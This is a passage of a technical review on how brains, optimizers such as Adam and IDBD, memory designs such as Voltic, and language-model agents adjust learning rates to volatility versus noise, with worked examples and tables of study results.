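The spouts changed equally often throughout the experiment, so it tested the response to noise but not to volatility. At a neuroscience conference in July 2026, researchers presented a mouse experiment that varied both. The mice worked for direct electrical stimulation of the brain, which keeps them motivated for thousands of trials, and the researchers changed the reward probabilities and how often the better option switched. Fitted learning rates varied with both factors, in line with the prediction that they rise with volatility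 and fall with noise. The best-fitting model estimated noise from prediction errors and tracked volatility with a rule of thumb. The conference abstract does not give the number of mice or the size of the effects. The rewards were all-or-nothing, so the noise and the probability of reward changed together.

In *Mechanisms of adjustments to different types of uncertainty in the reward environment*, Woo, Aguirre and colleagues analyzed similar foraging tasks in mice and monkeys and found a more mixed pattern. Mice learned more slowly when it was harder to tell which option was better, as they should if outcomes are noisy, but monkeys showed no significant effect. Both species learned more slowly when a switch in the reward probabilities was due, although an animal that expects change should learn faster. At those times the mice, unlike the monkeys, also forgot old values faster. This could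 partly substitute for a higher learning rate, since both reduce the influence of old outcomes.

Other monkey studies fit the theory better. Soltani and Koechlin (2021), in *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, cite one in which monkeys had higher learning rates in volatile environments than in stable ones, and another in which learning changed with the time since the last reversal. They also describe Costa and colleagues' finding that monkeys relied more on what they had already learned when reward probabilities were closer to 50%. The evidence that monkeys respond correctly to noise is therefore mixed, and most of it comes from tasks in which the noise depends on the reward probability.

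### Acetylcholine, norepinephrine and serotonin

A few small groups of neurons release chemicals across large parts of the brain, which makes them plausible regulators of learning speed. Yu and Dayan proposed that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and norepinephrine (also called noradrenaline) signals unexpected uncertainty. Piray and Daw point out that the shorthand often used for this proposal, "acetylcholine for noise, norepinephrine for change", leaves out part of the most detailed version of the theory, in which the true value both drifts and occasionally jumps. Only the jumps count as unexpected. Expected uncertainty includes everything else, so it rises with the volatility of the drift as well as with noise.

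*Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate*, a study of rats, notes that acetylcholine promotes associative learning and changes in cortical connections. If more acetylcholine means more learning, it matches estimation uncertainty better than noise. Norepinephrine also has a competing explanation, since several theories hold that it controls how readily an animal explores instead of sticking with its best option.

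The most direct recordings are of serotonin neurons. Grossman and colleagues recorded 66 of them in four mice during the two-spout task. Between trials, the firing rates of 35 of the neurons tracked the model's expected uncertainty, some rising with it and others falling. When an outcome arrived, brief changes in firing tracked unexpected uncertainty, which in this model is how far recent errors exceed their usual size.

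The same slow signal appeared in 28 of 41 neurons from five mice in a second task, in which an odor predicted water and the mice made no choices. But the animals' licking did not clearly show that their learning rate varied. Grossman and colleagues suggest that the brain may track such statistics without always using them. A correlation between firing and uncertainty alone therefore does not show that the neurons control learning.

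To test whether serotonin neurons control the learning rate, the researchers used a drug to inhibit them in three mice. How quickly the mice switched spouts then depended less on how reliable the better spout had been, as the researchers' model predicts when its learning rate can no longer adapt. The drug had no effect in four control mice, whose neurons lacked the receptor it acts on. This suggests that serotonin neurons help to adjust the learning rate, though the sample was small. The experiment doesn't show whether the signal that matters is expected or unexpected uncertainty, because the simulation of it removed both together. Serotonin neurons also connect to neurons that release acetylcholine and norepinephrine, so the effect may be indirect.

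Stimulating serotonin neurons seems to speed up learning. In *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards*, Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed an experiment in which mice chose between two ports with reward probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. On some trials, light activated the serotonin neurons of four genetically modified mice for one second as they reached the port. The outcomes of those trials had more influence on later choices, but only on choices made after a pause of more than about seven seconds. After shorter pauses, the mice mostly repeated a choice that had just been rewarded and abandoned one that had not, with or without stimulation. The same light had no such effect on four ordinary mice.

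If serotonin signaled only noise, the stimulation should have slowed learning. The result fits better with the brief signals at the time of the outcome. Matias, Lottem and colleagues (2017) found in *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility* that serotonin neurons respond both to outcomes that are better than expected and to outcomes that are worse. A general surprise signal would behave this way, and it could raise the learning rate whether or not the animal has inferred that its world is volatile.

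In 2025, Richard Naud and colleagues proposed a rival account in *Nature*, in which serotonin neurons signal how much reward an animal can expect in the near future. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Serotonin Signals the Brain's Best Guess About Future Rewards*, this "prospective code for value" predicts the neurons' activity better than earlier theories, including those based on surprise and uncertainty. In the proposed code, firing depends on the expected reward and on how fast that expectation is changing, so an unexpected reward causes a burst by suddenly raising expectations. *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value* supports the account with measurements showing that the size of the serotonin signal in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, depended on the value of the reward.

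Expected reward and uncertainty are easy to confuse in the two-spout task. Mice mostly chose the better spout, so they were usually comparing reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the spout with the higher expected reward was also more predictable. A neuron that fires more when rewards are plentiful would also appear to fire more when uncertainty is low. The odor task, which used reward probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, is more informative because uncertainty is the same at 0.2 and 0.8 but expected reward is four times as high at 0.8.

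*Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons* reanalyzed 37 neurons from this second task. It estimated that about 48% signaled expected reward, 42% thirst and 10% neither, with wide margins of error. Expected reward predicted firing only modestly, reducing the error on unseen trials by about 5% compared with a model in which firing stays constant. The estimate of expected reward that best fit the firing changed slowly, over about 125 trials on average, while the mice's licking depended mainly on much more recent rewards and on thirst. A reviewer objected that the measure of thirst, a count of the rewards a mouse had consumed, might reflect reward history instead of motivation. The reanalysis did not compare expected reward with uncertainty, so it cannot show which explains these neurons better.

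Neither account explains all the evidence. *Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex* reports that serotonin activity in the mouse cortex depends on how closely the animal's movements have recently matched what it saw. The study links this activity to the control of learning rates, and expected reward alone does not easily explain the result. However, changes in blood flow may have affected the measurements, and different serotonin neurons may carry different signals.

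### Volatility or belief updating in general?

A brain signal that rises in a volatile environment could reflect estimated volatility, estimation uncertainty or the learning rate. Piray and Daw point out that all three rise together when an experiment varies only volatility. The signal that Behrens and colleagues found in the human cingulate cortex is ambiguous for this reason. Varying noise as well would distinguish most of these possibilities. The table shows how each quantity should respond in a Kalman filter that knows the volatility and noise and has reached its steady state.

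| Quantity | When volatility rises | When noise rises |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | Rises | No change |
| Noise | No change | Rises |
| Estimation uncertainty | Rises | Rises |
| Typical size of prediction errors | Rises | Rises |
| Learning rate | Rises | Falls |
| Average squared change in the estimate | Rises | No change |

The first and last rows are identical, which makes volatility especially hard to tell from belief updating. In the steady state, the average squared change in the estimate is *P*² / (*P* + *s*), which always equals the volatility, *v*. Over a long period, a good estimate has to move as much as the true value does, however noisy the outcomes are. Comparing average activity between conditions therefore can't separate a volatility signal from a belief-updating signal, even in an experiment that varies both volatility and noise.

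Timing can distinguish an estimate of volatility from a belief-updating signal. An estimate of volatility should persist between outcomes and stay fairly high after an outcome that matches the prediction. A belief-updating signal should appear when the outcome arrives and be close to zero if the prediction was right. The brief serotonin responses look more like surprise or updating. The slow activity between trials persists as an estimate of volatility should, but it tracks the average size of prediction errors, which also rises with noise.

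The evidence for a specific role in volatility is strongest for the amygdala, because damage to it can reverse the response to a change instead of just weakening it. But Stolyarova and Izquierdo found evidence that the basolateral amygdala also responds to noise. They trained rats with rewards after steady delays, rewards after variable delays, or no rewards, and then measured gephyrin, a protein that indicates how many inhibitory receptors neurons have. Gephyrin in the basolateral amygdala was highest after variable delays, although the average delay had never changed. Variability made no difference to gephyrin in the orbitofrontal cortex, the region that seemed to handle noise in the lesion experiment.

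None of these recordings shows a signal specific to volatility. The conference experiment varied volatility and noise in the same mice, but its abstract reports only behavior. Recording neurons during a similar task would test whether any of the candidate signals is unaffected by noise and persists between outcomes. Ideally, the task would use graded rewards, so that noise could vary without changing the average reward.

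## How AI systems set their own rates of learning

Researchers can read a learning rule in software and work out how it responds to change and noise, but they have to infer an animal's learning rule from its behavior and neural activity.

### Why Adam slows down when the world speeds up

A neural network usually learns by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates a gradient, *g*, which measures how steeply the error rises as the weight increases, and then moves the weight a small step the other way. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), all weights share one step size, η. RMSProp, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2012, also keeps a running average, *q*, of each weight's squared gradient and divides by its square root:

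new weight = old weight − (η / √*q*) × *g*

Adam, introduced in 2015 and now the default for training large models, does the same division but replaces *g* with a running average of recent gradients, called momentum. Both methods add a small constant, ε, to the denominator for stability. The division keeps step sizes similar across weights whose gradients differ greatly.

In the game with the unseen bird, the only weight is the estimate of the bird's position. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the prediction error with its sign reversed. RMSProp then becomes the error-driven update, with a learning rate of η divided by the typical prediction error. A fast bird and a strong wind both make prediction errors larger, so both lower the rate, although the rate should rise when the bird is fast and fall only when the wind is strong.

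At the best steady rate, the average squared change in the estimate equals the volatility, *v*, so the rate multiplied by the typical prediction error is √*v*. RMSProp fixes this product at η, so it reaches the best rate only if η² equals *v*. Otherwise it acts much like a volatility-blind learner whose assumed volatility is η². The table shows where its rate settles with η tuned to the slow bird (η = 2) and *q* averaged over many bags.

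| Condition | Best rate | RMSProp's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow bird, light wind | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Slow bird, strong wind | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Fast bird, light wind | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Fast bird, strong wind | 0.57 | 0.12 |

RMSProp adapts its learning rate perfectly to the wind. But when the bird speeds up in a light wind, RMSProp's rate falls by almost two thirds, even though the best rate doubles. Its squared error would be about 190, compared with 62 at the best rate and 82 if the rate had stayed at 0.39. Momentum does not solve this, because it spreads the effect of each gradient over later steps without changing the total.

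*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* reports the same failure in a simulation. The speed of the target's drift changed every 50,000 steps, and RMSProp adjusted its step size in the wrong direction. The noise level stayed constant, so the simulation could not show that RMSProp handles noise well.

In *Adapt or Forget*, Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026) compared Adam with plain SGD on four problems in which the target followed a random walk. SGD tracked the target better when drift was high and noise low, and Adam did better when drift was low and noise high. In their theory, momentum explains part of this difference. Adam keeps a share β of its old average at each step. As β rises, the part of its possible error that comes from outdated gradients grows with β², while the part that comes from noise shrinks with (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is about 0.05 at the common setting of β = 0.9.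 These formulas are upper limits on Adam's error, so the theory alone doesn't prove that SGD is better under fast drift.

The theory could also explain earlier reports that a larger ε stabilizes Adam when tasks change. A larger ε makes the step size depend less on the squared gradients, which can't be used to distinguish change from noise. But it can make the steps smaller, which slows adaptation.

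Engineers usually add a schedule that shrinks the learning rate η during training. This suits a fixed target, since a learner should make smaller updates as its estimation uncertainty falls. If the target moves when η is already close to zero, the network can hardly follow it, even if the gradients reflect the change.

### Raising the rate when errors agree

Richard Sutton's Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta algorithm, or IDBD, uses the order of the errors as well as their size. Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, designed it for a simple linear learner with a separate learning rate for each input. For a single estimate, such as the bird's position, it adds two lines to the error-driven update:

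log of the rate = old log of the rate + θ × error × *h*

new *h* = (1 − rate) × *h* + rate × error

Here *h* is a fading record of recent updates, and θ controls how fast the learning rate changes. If the latest error has the same sign as the recent updates, the estimate is lagging and the rate rises. If the signs differ, the estimate has been overshooting and the rate falls.

For example, with θ at 0.01 and *h* starting at zero, IDBD raises a learning rate from 0.2 to 0.23 after errors of +10 and +8, which suggest that the bird has moved. It lowers a rate from 0.8 to 0.42 after errors of +10 and −8, which suggest a gust of wind.

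IDBD uses the same correlation over time that separates volatility from noise in a random walk. This correlation is zero at the best constant learning rate, so IDBD stops raising or lowering the rate there. It never estimates volatility or noise, and it doesn't need to, because the best constant rate depends only on their ratio. But it learns this ratio gradually, and it has no measure of estimation uncertainty that would speed up learning right after a jump.

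In the simulation where RMSProp moved the wrong way, IDBD tracked the best step size. Another problem had 20 inputs. The target weights for five of them sometimes flipped between +1 and −1, while the other 15 stayed at zero. Because all the inputs had the same variance, Adam and RMSProp gave them all the same step size and did slightly worse than plain SGD. IDBD kept the step size high for the five changing weights and lowered it for the rest, and it performed as well as SGD with the best step sizes set in advance.

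IDBD has not replaced Adam, partly because it is sensitive to the scale of the data. The change in the log of the rate depends on the product of two errors, so measuring position in millimeters instead of centimeters makes the adjustment 100 times larger. When the 2024 paper *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* compared targets that flipped between ±0.1, ±1 and ±10, the best θ shifted by five orders of magnitude. Autostep, a 2012 variant, removes most of this sensitivity, but the 2024 paper described practical step-size optimization for deep networks as an open problem.

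More recent methods borrow parts of the idea. *Swift-Sarsa* (Javed and Sutton, 2025) combines step-size optimization with a limit on the effective learning rate, for linear agents that choose actions. In the paper's test, only a few input signals mattered for the agent's decisions, and the rest were random signals whose distribution kept changing. The agent learned which signals to use without prior knowledge of the task's structure. Learning to ignore irrelevant inputs is a different skill from recognizing noise in the rewards.

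*Online Learning-guided Learning Rate Adaptation via Gradient Alignment* (Jiang, Kavis and Mokhtari, 2025) presents a method that sets one learning rate for a whole deep network by checking whether gradients agree. After each step, the method calculates a second gradient on fresh data, at a random point between the old weights and the new ones. The learning rate is the total agreement between such pairs so far, divided by the total squared size of the gradients, with an adjustment for curvature. The two gradients share the true slope but not the noise, so noise increases the denominator but, on average, not the numerator. In experiments with SGD and Adam, the method made training much less sensitive to the initial learning rate, across values from 0.00001 to 1.

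However, the method assumes that the data distribution stays fixed. Its totals include every step since training began, so a change late in training would affect the rate only slowly. It also needs two independent samples of the same situation, which a learner that sees one outcome per trial doesn't have.

Other recent work limits the step size only to keep learning stable. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) uses an optimizer called ObGD in reinforcement learning agents that learn from each experience as it arrives. ObGD calculates an upper bound on how much an update can change the network's predictions, and reduces the step size if that bound is too high. The bound grows with the prediction error, so a large error can lead to a smaller step, whether it came from a change in the environment or from noise.

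IDBD may also describe how people learn. In *Modelling human exploration with light-weight meta reinforcement learning algorithms*, Ferguson, Fyshe and White (2025) had 204 people choose among four options whose rewards jumped, drifted or stayed stable. A version of IDBD predicted choices better than a constant learning rate or a Kalman filter for 64% of people when rewards jumped, 59% when they drifted and 88% when they were stable. But the researchers fitted each person's starting expectations only in the IDBD model and fixed them at 100 points in the other two, which may explain part of IDBD's advantage. The noise was also the same in all three tasks, so the result doesn't show that people lower their learning rate when outcomes become noisier.

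### Networks that learn how to learn

A network can also acquire a learning rule that nobody programmed. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning on long series of related tasks. When they then froze the weights and gave the networks new tasks, the networks still improved within each task, because their internal activity carried information from one trial to the next. The slow training of the weights had produced a second, faster learning process. Researchers call this approach meta-reinforcement learning.

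One of their simulations used a task like that of Behrens and colleagues, with stable and volatile phases. The trained network behaved as if it had a higher learning rate in the volatile phases, even though its weights did not change and its program contained no such rate.

What a network like this learns depends on its training tasks. If volatility varies across those tasks but noise does not, a learning rule that ignores noise can get as much reward as one that distinguishes noise from volatility, so training does not favor making the distinction. The designers would have to vary noise independently of volatility to make the distinction useful.

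### Voltic: a memory with separate volatility and noise

A different approach builds the distinction between volatility and noise into the network. *Voltic* (Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray, 2026) applies the Kalman filter to a language model's memory. Piray and Daw also developed the joint model of volatility and noise.

Some language models summarize the text so far in a memory of fixed size, which they update with every token (a word or part of a word). The memory is a grid of numbers that links keys to values, as a phone book links names to phone numbers. When a new token arrives, the model looks up the value stored for that token's key, compares it with the token's own value, and corrects the memory by a fraction of the difference, as in the error-driven update described earlier. In earlier designs, such as that of the open-weight model Kimi Linear, the network calculates this fraction, called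 the write strength, directly from the current token.

Hejabi and colleagues showed that these designs have the form of a Kalman filter that is equally uncertain about every part of a key. Voltic drops this restriction. A key is a list of numbers, or coordinates, and Voltic tracks a separate uncertainty for each one. In the simpler of its two versions, each token triggers the following steps:

1. The network calculates a key, a value, a volatility for each coordinate and a single noise level from the token.
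2. It reduces the old uncertainty of each coordinate by a decay factor and adds the volatility. Call the result *p*.
3. It adds the noise level to the sum of *p* × key² over all coordinates. Call this total *d*.
4. It writes to each coordinate with a strength of *p* × key / *d*, multiplied by the difference between the new value and the one in memory.
5. It lowers the uncertainty of each coordinate according to how much the token revealed about it.

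Suppose a key has two equal coordinates of 0.71, their uncertainties after step 2 are 4 and 1, and the noise is 2.5. The total *d* is 5. The write strengths are 0.57 and 0.14, so the more uncertain coordinate changes four times as much. If the noise were 7.5, *d* would be 10 and both write strengths would halve. With a single coordinate and a key of 1, the write strength is *p* / (*p* + noise), which is the ordinary Kalman learning rate.

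This version is called Voltic-D. The other version, Voltic-Q, has no decay, and it also tracks how the uncertainties of different coordinates are related within blocks of four tokens. In both versions, the network learns during training how to calculate volatility and noise from a token.

To test the design, Hejabi and colleagues trained small models to memorize 16 or 64 key-value pairs. Each pair appeared three times, and the model then had to give the value for each key. In the standard task, the values never changed. In the volatile task, each value had a 30% chance of changing before the second appearance and again before the third, and the model had to give the latest one. In the noisy task, the true value stayed the same, but each appearance had a 25% chance of showing a wrong value. The last task combined volatility and noise.

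The table shows the average accuracy over five training runs. KDA is the memory design from Kimi Linear, and GDN-2 is a related design. KLA is another memory based on the Kalman filter, and its volatility doesn't depend on the input. The xLSTM row is for the version that mixes two kinds of memory. The bottom row is the highest possible accuracy, calculated by assuming that wrong values are random and rarely coincide.

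| Model | Standard | Volatile | Noisy | Volatile and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltic-D | 100% | 99% | 88% | 70% |
| Voltic-Q | 100% | 99% | 88% | 73% |
| KDA | 100% | 49% | 84% | 71% |
| GDN-2 | 100% | 70% | 71% | 65% |
| KLA | 85% | 75% | 69% | 48% |
| xLSTM | 100% | 87% | 86% | 65% |
| Best possible | 100% | 100% | 89% | 75% |

Voltic came close to the limit on the volatile and noisy tasks, and no other model was strong on both. Some of the gap may come from how easily each model trains. KDA and GDN-2 succeeded in some runs of the volatile task and failed in others. A standard Transformer scored about 3% on each of the three harder tasks but recovered much of the lost accuracy after training on an easier one.

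The combined task is a weaker test than it appears. No strategy can do better than copying the latest value, although Hejabi and colleagues write that the latest appearance is not enough to solve the task. Suppose the first two appearances agree and the third differs. The relative probability that the value changed and was shown correctly is 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225, while the relative probability that it stayed the same and was shown wrongly is 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175. The latest value is therefore the best guess even in this case, and copying it every time gives 75% accuracy, higher than any model reached. Voltic-Q's lead shows that it stores and overwrites values more reliably, but not that it can tell a change from an error. A better test would vary the rates of change and error between sequences, so that the model had to infer them.

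The researchers also fixed either the volatility or the noise level at 0.5 after training, to see how much the models relied on each. With the noise level fixed, accuracy fell most on the noisy task, which suggests that the models use the noise level to handle noise. Accuracy fell sharply on every task when volatility was fixed, even on the standard task, where nothing changes. But fixing volatility also makes the uncertainty the same for every coordinate, so this result shows that the model relies on separate uncertainties, not that it uses them to detect change.

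Voltic and the other recurrent designs had similar average scores on eight reasoning tests, within about one percentage point of each other, when used in language models with 45 million parameters. Voltic-Q was better at finding facts in long prompts, averaging 15 out of 100, compared with 5 for GDN-2, the best of the other designs. But Voltic-Q's results varied widely between training runs, and KDA scored higher on another group of retrieval tests. Nobody has yet tested Voltic in a large model.

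Voltic's main limitation as a model of learning is that it calculates volatility and noise from the input, not from what the memory currently holds. Suppose a text gives the same phone number for a person twice and then a different one. A full Bayesian learner would revise its estimates of volatility and noise in response to the conflict. A single Voltic layer calculates both from the new token before comparing it with the memory, so the conflict can't affect them. It can still learn that a phrase such as "has moved to" usually signals a change, or that a garbled word is unreliable. In a model with several layers, the output of one layer may carry signs of a conflict into the next, so the whole network is less limited than any single layer.

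Hejabi and colleagues deliberately left out this dependence so that the program could calculate the write strengths separately from the memory, which makes training on long texts much faster.

### Updates driven by surprise alone

A belief update can respond to a conflict between new evidence and the current belief regardless of its likely cause. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, used such an update to choose practice problems for a language model in reinforcement learning. The model learns most from problems it solves on some attempts and fails on others, so the program estimates how much the results vary for each problem and updates that estimate as the model improves.

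Surprise, *z*, is the prediction error divided by the program's current uncertainty about the estimate. If *n* is the weight of the earlier evidence, measured in outcomes, the update is equivalent to a learning rate of

1 / (1 + *n* × exp(−*z*²))

In McKenzie and colleagues' rule, when earlier evidence counts as much as nine outcomes, the learning rate is 0.10 for an outcome that matches the estimate, 0.23 for a surprise of 1, 0.86 for a surprise of 2 and almost 1 for a surprise of 3. Like the change-point rule for the helicopter game, it discards old evidence after a large error. But the change-point rule compares the error with the known scatter of outcomes and the chance of a jump. McKenzie and colleagues' rule has no separate value for the noise, so its learning rate goes up when outcomes begin to scatter more widely.

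The rule has a partial safeguard, because a surprise also increases the program's uncertainty, which makes the next error of the same size count as less surprising. But this uncertainty is a single number that combines noise with possible change, so the program has no way to separate an increase caused by one from an increase caused by the other.

Noise is common in this setting. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, eight attempts will all succeed about 43% of the time. When they do, the results don't vary, and the model appears to have nothing left to learn from the problem, though its ability hasn't changed.

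Overreacting may do little harm here, because the model does improve during training and the program can return to a problem later. Methods that used these beliefs chose problems with varied results about 40% more often than random selection did. However, McKenzie and colleagues did not report a comparison with an update that estimates noise separately, so the gain doesn't show that surprise alone is the better signal.

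### When a network can no longer learn

A neural network can also fail to adapt to a change because long training has made it less able to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. In a 2023 study, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model, even though the tasks had not become harder.

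One cause of loss of plasticity is growth in the weights. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the output almost unchanged, so the effect of a step depends on its size relative to the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, call this relative size the effective learning rate. When the weights triple in size, the effective rate falls to a third with Adam and to a ninth with plain gradient descent, even though the engineer's setting hasn't changed. Researchers have also linked loss of plasticity to changes in the curvature of the loss.

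Lyle and colleagues call their remedy re-warming. It restores the weights to their original size after each update and raises the learning rate again at intervals. They first tried it on grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. They trained a small Transformer to add numbers modulo 117, using a fifth of all possible pairs. It typically memorized these within about 1,000 steps, but could take far longer to solve new ones. Re-warming could make the network learn the general rule at any point in training.

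The same method improved performance on new data in image classification with a growing dataset and helped in reinforcement learning. The increase in learning rate had to be temporary because a network that keeps a high rate can't make the fine adjustments good performance requires.

Re-warming restores a network's ability to change, but it has to happen at the right time. A fixed schedule raises the learning rate whether or not anything has changed. Lyle and colleagues also suggest a trigger that adds up increases in the loss over time and raises the rate when the total is large enough. One bad batch of data need not set it off, but a lasting increase in noise could, because noisier data also raise the loss, and the network would then learn faster when it should learn more slowly.

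More plasticity isn't always helpful. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) trained agents in worlds that changed gradually. In one, a simulated body had to walk while its mass kept changing. In another, the floor became more or less slippery, so the agent's actions sometimes failed. Methods that protect existing knowledge did better than methods that reset parts of the network to keep it flexible. Most earlier studies of plasticity had used abrupt changes between tasks, which make old knowledge less useful. In many of Chua and colleagues' tests, similar conditions returned later, which also made old knowledge worth keeping.

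One method keeps several linked copies of what the agent has learned. The fastest copy follows recent experience, while the slower ones change gradually and pull the fast copy back toward older knowledge. This lets the agent react to a change without losing what it knew. However, the agent does not infer whether a surprise came from change or from noise.

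## How language model agents respond to change and to noise

A language model with frozen weights can still learn from the outcomes listed in its prompt, and researchers can estimate its learning rate from its choices, as they do with people. The fitted rate describes the model's behavior and doesn't imply that the model calculates an error-driven update internally.

### Detecting a jump with fixed weights

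Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, proved that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can adapt to a sudden change without changing its weights. Their network reads pairs of inputs and outputs that follow one linear rule up to an unknown point and another rule after it. The network keeps running totals of the data and, for each possible change point, subtracts the total up to that point, which leaves only the data after it. It makes a prediction from each remaining set of data, then averages the predictions, giving more weight to the change points that fit the data better. This method can approximate the exact Bayesian calculation to any desired accuracy.

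They also trained small transformers on series of 30 pairs in which the rule changed between the 10th and 20th pair. The trained transformers closely matched the Bayesian calculation. Before the change, they made larger errors than a network given the time of the change in advance, because they had to allow for a change at any moment. The proof assumes a fixed, known amount of noise, so it shows that a transformer can detect change but doesn't show that it can also estimate noise.

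An ordinary language model can do something similar without special training. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the small open model Llama-3.2-1B a list of 1,000 numbers scattered around 300 with a standard deviation of 100, followed by numbers scattered around 700, and looked at the probabilities it assigned to each possible next number. The average of its predictions moved quickly to 700. Their spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal, much as estimation uncertainty rises after a jump and then shrinks. When the average of the input numbers kept alternating between 300 and 700, the model adapted faster to later switches than to the first ones.

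Sarfati and colleagues compared the model with an "ideal observer", which adapted much more slowly because it assumes that nothing ever changes and averages all the numbers so far. After 100 numbers around 700, it would still predict about 336. Any learner that discounts old data would adapt faster. The jump was also four times the standard deviation, so a single number near 700 was strong evidence of a change.

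In other lists, the average stayed at 500 and the standard deviation ranged from 20 to 200. The model's internal activity and its predictions reflected these differences, so it can represent noise. Sarfati and colleagues did not report how fast the model adapts to the same jump at different noise levels. That comparison would show whether the model uses its estimate of noise to set its learning rate.

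### A reversal task beside human data

Making good choices may be harder for language models than predicting numbers. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had language models choose 250 times between two planets, E and V. Each choice won or lost 100 coins. In one state, E paid 80% of the time and V 20%. In another, these chances were reversed, and in a third, both planets paid half the time. The state changed once at least 7 of the last 10 choices matched the current state's target planet, or after 16 trials if that hadn't happened.

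In the fixed order, the states cycled repeatedly from E better, to equal, to V better. In the random order, either of the other two states could come next. The prompt stated that the better planet might change several times and that even choosing it would sometimes lose coins. It also listed all earlier choices and outcomes and requested a single-letter reply. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 each completed 200 runs in each order. The table compares their averages with one set of human data.

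| Player | Order | Switched after a loss | Choices of the old planet after a change | Wins in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 4% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 24% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

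After a win, all three models chose the same planet again more than 93% of the time. After a loss, they switched much less often than people did. The fourth column shows perseveration, the number of times in a row a player kept choosing the formerly better planet.

Switching less often than people can be reasonable, since even the better planet loses coins on one trial in five. If the state has a 10% chance of changing on each trial, a rough Bayesian calculation suggests that a player who has had a run of wins should stay after one loss and leave after two in a row. After a full reversal, a player following this rule would leave after about three trials on average. People were close to that, while Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 took more than twice as long. DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly responded to losses. In the fixed order, choosing at random would have won about 125 times, because the two planets'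 chances of a win always add up to 100%. DeepSeek-V3.2 won only 84 times, so it must have chosen the worse planet on most trials.

Wang and colleagues fitted an error-driven model with separate learning rates for wins and losses. The model also has a choice consistency, which sets how reliably a player picks the planet it currently values more. If the two values differ by 0.5, a player with a consistency of 8.5 picks the better one 99% of the time, and a player with a consistency of 1.3 does so 66% of the time. These are the estimates for the random order and for people:

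| Player | Learning rate after wins | Learning rate after losses | Choice consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 7.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.25 | 0.26 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 7.0 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was rigid mainly because it learned almost nothing from losses. Gemini-3-Flash learned as much from losses as from wins, but it chose so consistently that it stayed on the old planet even when that planet had only a small remaining advantage. This description depends on which model is fitted. In a second version of the model, a win on one planet also lowers the value of the other, so a player has to undo both effects before switching. With this version, Gemini-3-Flash's learning rate is 0.38 after wins and only 0.15 after losses. Wang and colleagues also warn that a very high fitted learning rate, like that of people, may arise because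 players quickly recognize a reversal, rather than because they rely on the latest outcome.

They conclude that the models respond to volatility by sticking more firmly to their choices, because perseveration was longer in the random order. The design doesn't support this well. The same rule triggered a change of state in both orders, so only the sequence of states differed. In the random order, the task can go from E being better to the planets being equal and back to E being better, in which case staying with E is correct but counts as perseveration. This happens in about a quarter of the states that have a better planet, and never in the fixed order. The perseveration count can also continue past the next change. No state lasted longer than 16 trials, so DeepSeek-V3.2's averages of 20 and 27 must include later states, in which its old choice may have been right again. Old choices becoming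 correct again could also help explain why all three models won more often in the random order.

### When nothing changes

A low learning rate is correct in a stable environment. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on a bandit task, in which players choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. The models chose between two planets whose chances of giving a reward never changed. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models collected about 73 or 74 rewards in 100 trials at their best settings, close to the 75 expected from always choosing the better planet. When both gave a reward 25% of the time, the models usually settled on one planet almost at random and rarely left it, but this did not reduce their rewards on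 average.

Group learning rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.22 when the planets were equally good and from 0.17 to 0.33 when one was better. Volatility was zero in both versions, and every planet's outcomes had the same variance (0.25 × 0.75). A learner that responded only to volatility and noise would have used the same learning rates in both. The fitted rates must therefore partly reflect something else, such as how often the model won. Choice consistency was close to 5, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed, which may have distorted the learning rate estimates.

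Other models have made the opposite mistake. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choices between options with fixed payoff probabilities. After each of 100 trials, players saw what both options had paid. In one task, a risky option gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, while the safe option always paid 0. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option on the next trial and then went back to it.

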